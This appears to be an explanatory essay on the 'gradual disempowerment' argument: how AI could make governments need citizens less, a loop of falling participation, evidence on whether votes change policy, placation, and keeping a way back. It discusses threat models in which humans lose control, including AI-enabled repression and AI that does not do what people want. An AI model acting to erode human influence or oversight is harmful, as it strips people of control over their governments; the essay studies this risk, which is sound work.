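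Rentier states already resemble this. They get most of their money from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people, and Kulveit and colleagues say this makes them less dependent on their citizens and less responsive to them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and urges governments to act before they lose their incentive to serve the public. It exaggerates in claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, since the Saudi state spends heavily on its citizens even though it gives them little say in government.

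Norway also earns a lot from oil and is still a responsive democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. Established democracies might therefore cope with AI revenue better than the comparison suggests. But Norway's oil never replaced its workers, and the government still depends on them.

Taxing AI could fund support for people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't restore their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

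Governments have also needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance could make a government less afraid of its own forces and better able to stop protests before they grow. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave has to worry about strikes and officers who won't obey him, and AI could reduce both worries.

Even if governments always accepted election results, voters might control less. Politicians could come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to an emperor whose officials decide what he reads. Its example is Australia's Robodebt scheme. The scheme's debt notices were presumed correct, which made them very hard for poor people to challenge and kept the government from seeing the harm. Still, the scale of the injustice eventually forced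 a public inquiry, so the complaints did reach the government.

### Replies to the argument

The argument has reached a wide audience. CBS News covered it in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Critics have disagreed with the argument for different reasons.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose work has no economic value. But it expects power to pass to a small number of business owners, executives and officials rather than away from all humans. If AI systems do what their owners want, the few dozen people who run the leading companies and countries could ask those systems for honest warnings and agree not to give up control. The reply guesses that, if AI does what its owners want, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe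 caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

A small ruling group might deliberately weaken elections to protect its position, while in Kulveit and colleagues' account voters can lose influence without anyone intending it. An ordinary voter loses influence in either case, so the difference may matter to her mainly because it affects what she could do about it.

The reply's further suggestion that a gradual problem leaves time to respond is true only if people keep enough influence to do so. Someone who waits until the government no longer needs her may have little left to bargain with.

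*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, expects politics to provide the protection, because humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that votes will still influence governments when they need citizens less, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, finding that AI has concentrated capital and strengthened technology companies' interest in capturing their regulators.

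Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual decline leave out conflict. In these accounts, feedback makes things worse but never slows the decline, so society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organize, resist and provoke counter-movements, possibly before the most advanced AI exists. The votes against data centers fit this prediction. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check. They conclude that a company can use its wealth to change laws and public opinion as easily as a state can use laws to restrain the company.

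### How rights could fall out of use

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require anyone to stop voting. Unused rights could add to the problem through a loop with four steps:

1. Citizens' actual influence falls because the government needs them less.
2. Citizens notice, and their felt influence falls.
3. They use their rights less and do less to defend them.
4. The government responds to them even less, which lowers their actual influence again.

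There is some evidence for the second step. Danes felt less competent in local politics after their municipalities merged, and educated Europeans thought their governments less responsive where lenders or debt limited what those governments could do. With AI, people might blame the computer system rather than the government. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that when nobody can explain automated decisions, citizens become resigned to them instead of objecting. But if public services improve at the same time, many people may not notice that they have lost influence, and the loop would stop here.

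The third step looks weak for voting, since experiments that raised people's sense of influence had modest effects on action, and American turnout rose while efficacy fell. It may be stronger for defending rights. Someone who hasn't been to a council meeting in ten years may not find out that the council has stopped taking questions from the public. Kulveit and colleagues also expect it to become easier for governments to take rights away, so people who defend their rights only weakly might lose them.

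### Whether votes change policy

The fourth step depends on whether governments behave differently when fewer people vote. Some of the best evidence comes from a change in Brazil that made more people's votes count.

In the early 1990s, 23 percent of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Yet the paper ballot had only written instructions, and voters had to write down a candidate's name or number. In São Paulo, they had to choose from more than 1,200 candidates for the state legislature. Officials threw out huge numbers of blank or incorrect ballots. Brazil then introduced voting machines, mainly to make counting faster and cheaper. The machines had a keypad like a telephone's, showed a photograph of the chosen candidate and warned voters who typed an invalid number.

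In 1998, Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for everyone, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. The machines raised the share of votes that were valid in state legislature elections by more than 10 percentage points. Turnout didn't change, so the additional valid votes came from people who were already going to the polls. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate.

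Fujiwara used the timing of the switch to test whether policy changed. Suppose 80 percent of voters in one state lived in large municipalities, compared with 30 percent in another. Those voters switched to machines between the 1994 and 1998 elections. The remaining 20 percent in the first state and 70 percent in the second switched by 2002. If counting poor people's votes increases health spending, spending should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002, a reversal that few other causes would produce.

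Spending did follow this pattern. Fujiwara estimated that giving about a tenth of Brazilian voters a vote that counted raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Poor Brazilians rely on public health care much more than rich ones. Among uneducated mothers, the share who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies with a low birth weight fell by half a point. More educated mothers saw no such changes.

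Australia's states made voting compulsory at different times in the early twentieth century. Before then, wealthy Australians voted at higher rates than working-class ones. Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, found that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points. For example, if turnout rose from 67 to 91 percent, Labor's share rose from 45 to 53 percent, and existing voters didn't change their minds, about three-quarters of the new voters must have chosen Labor. Fowler also found that national pension spending rose compared with other wealthy countries, though this is weaker evidence because it concerns a single country.

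More voting doesn't always change policy. Austrian states introduced and repealed compulsory voting at different times after the Second World War. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) found that compulsory voting raised turnout from about 80 to 90 percent but had no detectable effect on state spending or on which parties won. The additional voters tended to have little interest in politics and no party allegiance.

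The increase in Austria was about as large as in Brazil, so the number of added voters can't explain the difference. The Brazilians had already taken the trouble to vote, and they shared a need for public clinics. If added voters share no strong preferences, politicians have no reason to change policy for them.

*Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* found a much larger effect in Switzerland, where compulsory voting increased support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points. Voters in a referendum decide on a policy directly, so even people who don't follow parties can affect the result.

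The loop therefore depends on who stops voting. Governments may carry on as before if people with few political opinions drop out, but if most of the dropouts are workers who have lost their jobs to AI, governments could neglect retraining or unemployment benefits because the people who need them no longer vote.

### A simple model of the loop

The model below is only an illustration. Suppose something causes participation to fall by 10 percentage points, and each one-point fall leads, through the loop, to a further fall of g points. If g is 0.3, the first 10 points lead to another 3, those 3 lead to another 0.9, and so on:

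total fall = 10 + 10g + 10g² + … = 10/(1 − g)

With g at 0.3, the total is about 14.3 points.

| g | Total fall after a first fall of 10 points |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 1 or more | Continues until nobody takes part |

If g is below 1, each fall in participation is smaller than the last, and participation settles at a new level. If g is exactly 1, every fall of 10 points causes another fall of 10 points. If g is above 1, each fall is larger than the last. In the first row, g is negative because losing influence makes people angry and some of them start participating again, as Jedlička expects.

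No study appears to have estimated g for AI. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence is in serious danger as an open research question.

We can get a rough idea of what a runaway loop would require by splitting g into three parts. Put participation, responsiveness and felt influence each on a scale from 0 to 100. Then g is the product of:

- how far responsiveness falls when participation falls by one point
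- how far felt influence falls when responsiveness falls by one point
- how far participation falls when felt influence falls by one point

If these were 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, for example, g would be 0.3.

Only the last of the three has an experimental estimate, and it is rough. In the climate cartoon study, raising efficacy by one standard deviation would have increased donations or interest in marches by at most 8 to 10 percentage points. If a standard deviation is 30 points on the scale, a one-point fall in felt influence lowers participation by at most about 0.3 points. For g to reach 1, a one-point fall in participation would have to lower felt influence by more than 3 points. That seems unlikely in normal times, although donating to a climate group is a poor proxy for voting.

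But g probably isn't constant. A party might keep campaigning in a neighborhood as turnout drops from 60 to 40 percent, then give up on it at 30 percent. Residents would suddenly have much better reason to feel ignored. In contrast, the last people still voting may do so out of duty and might continue whatever the government does.

Losing economic power could also contribute to the loop. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people who lose economic power have less money to support political institutions, which weakens those institutions and makes them less able to regulate the companies that gained from the change.

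If AI keeps reducing the government's need for citizens, participation could fall a lot even if the loop is weak. Suppose this reduced need directly lowers participation by 2 points a year for 20 years, or 40 points in all. With g at 0.3, the total fall would eventually be about 57 points. The loop would account for only 17 of those points, so strengthening people's sense of influence would address the smaller part of the problem.

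The model also leaves out the possibility that participation stays high while influence disappears.

### Voting without leverage

If governments respond to people mainly because they need their work and taxes, persuading everyone to vote may not help once that need is gone. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) questions how much elections achieve even today. It points out that countries with free elections and universal suffrage still have great inequalities of wealth and power, and predicts that democracy will do no better at holding AI companies to account.

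The Brazilian results are evidence against the strongest version of this view. The people whose votes began to count did the same jobs and paid the same taxes as before, so the change in the health budget must have come from their votes rather than their economic importance. Similarly, retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on their pensions, partly because so many of them vote.

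However, voters in both examples live in countries that still need most of their citizens' work. The threat of strikes or unrest may be part of why Brazilian politicians had to accept election results. Pensioners have working children who would object if the government abandoned their parents. No country has yet held elections while needing hardly any of its people's work, so nobody knows how much voting would achieve on its own.

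### Placation

A government could also try to interrupt the loop by making people feel more influential without giving them more influence. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programs, warned about something similar in her 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She called the middle rungs, which include consultation and placation, tokenism.

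Arnstein called it "placation" when officials let citizens advise but keep the right to decide. For example, a city might put a few hand-picked poor residents on a board where other members can always outvote them. An AI company could do the same by inviting three members of the public onto a panel of twenty.

Making people feel more influential can placate them, but it can also give them real influence. Suppose 100,000 people each wrongly believe that their own vote is likely to decide an election. If that belief gets them to the polls, their votes together may change who governs. The same false confidence achieves nothing if it leads them to answer a consultation that officials have already decided to ignore.

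A useful test is whether what people said could have changed the decision. The data center ballots with binding results pass, but Colombia's consultation on AI ethics, which left the plan almost unchanged, probably doesn't. Placating people may also backfire if they suspect that a hearing is only for show.

### Feeling more capable while losing influence

AI could make people feel more capable even if nobody intends to placate them. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Most interviews took place in participants' homes or offices and lasted about two hours.

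Participants commonly said AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. A business owner felt she had gone from fulfilling 60 percent of her potential to more than 80 percent. A father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about autism so he could judge how good his son's clinicians were, and said he no longer felt out of control.

Few participants felt any more able to influence the job market, the government or AI. A German participant, Elsa, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about how AI would affect society and said, "I can't stop it." Many participants worried about AI's effects on society but didn't plan to use it less.

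The researchers chose heavy users, so the sample is weak evidence about people in general, and the study was a Google project. The study also can't show how the new confidence affects people's politics. That confidence may make them less likely to act together. If a chatbot helps a woman win an appeal against a wrongly calculated welfare payment, she may see no need to join a campaign to fix the formula, and people who can't manage an appeal would then lose an ally.

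People could also come to use their rights more. Political participation tends to be more closely linked to feeling competent than to believing that officials listen, so a woman who has just won a dispute with the welfare office might go on to challenge her council. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims and compare them with earlier statements, making politicians easier to hold to account. He also describes a bad scenario in which AI helps a state watch its citizens for signs of dissent.

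Researchers could test these possibilities by giving some people a chatbot that helps with official forms and seeing whether they later attend more or fewer public meetings than people without one.

### Keeping a way back

Lost influence is much less serious if people can recover it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Formal rights that people seldom use might still give them a way to regain influence.

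A small group of returning voters can change the result of an election where turnout is low. Suppose a country has 10 million eligible voters but only 3 million vote, 1.8 million for the ruling party and 1.2 million for the opposition. If a tenth of the 7 million non-voters return and all support the opposition, it wins by 1.9 million to 1.8 million. If the government had taken the right to vote away from those 7 million people, they would have to win it back without being able to vote for anyone who promised to restore it.

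Unused votes can also restrain a government before anyone returns to voting. A minister who thinks that cutting pensions would bring a million angry nonvoters to the polls may leave pensions alone. Participation could then fall a long way without responsiveness falling much, and g would be small. The restraint works only while the minister believes that those nonvoters could organize and would find out about a cut.

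Legal rights aren't enough by themselves. According to *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), citizens can safely leave lawmaking to representatives only while they can still understand, criticize and replace them. This takes journalism, education, opposition parties, courts and ordinary public argument. If citizens rely on AI for all of these, they might keep the vote but no longer be able to tell when they need to use it.

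The government also has to be able to carry out the result. A vote to limit AI would achieve little if officials could no longer run the tax system or the power grid without the AI they had been told to remove. People have a better chance of recovering influence if they act while human staff can still do the work.

*A democratic minimalist's response* (2026) defends regular elections and changes of power as valuable in themselves, even when they produce bad results. Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a more practical reason to protect them. If nobody knows when citizens will lose their other sources of leverage, it is risky to give up the vote just because few people use it now.
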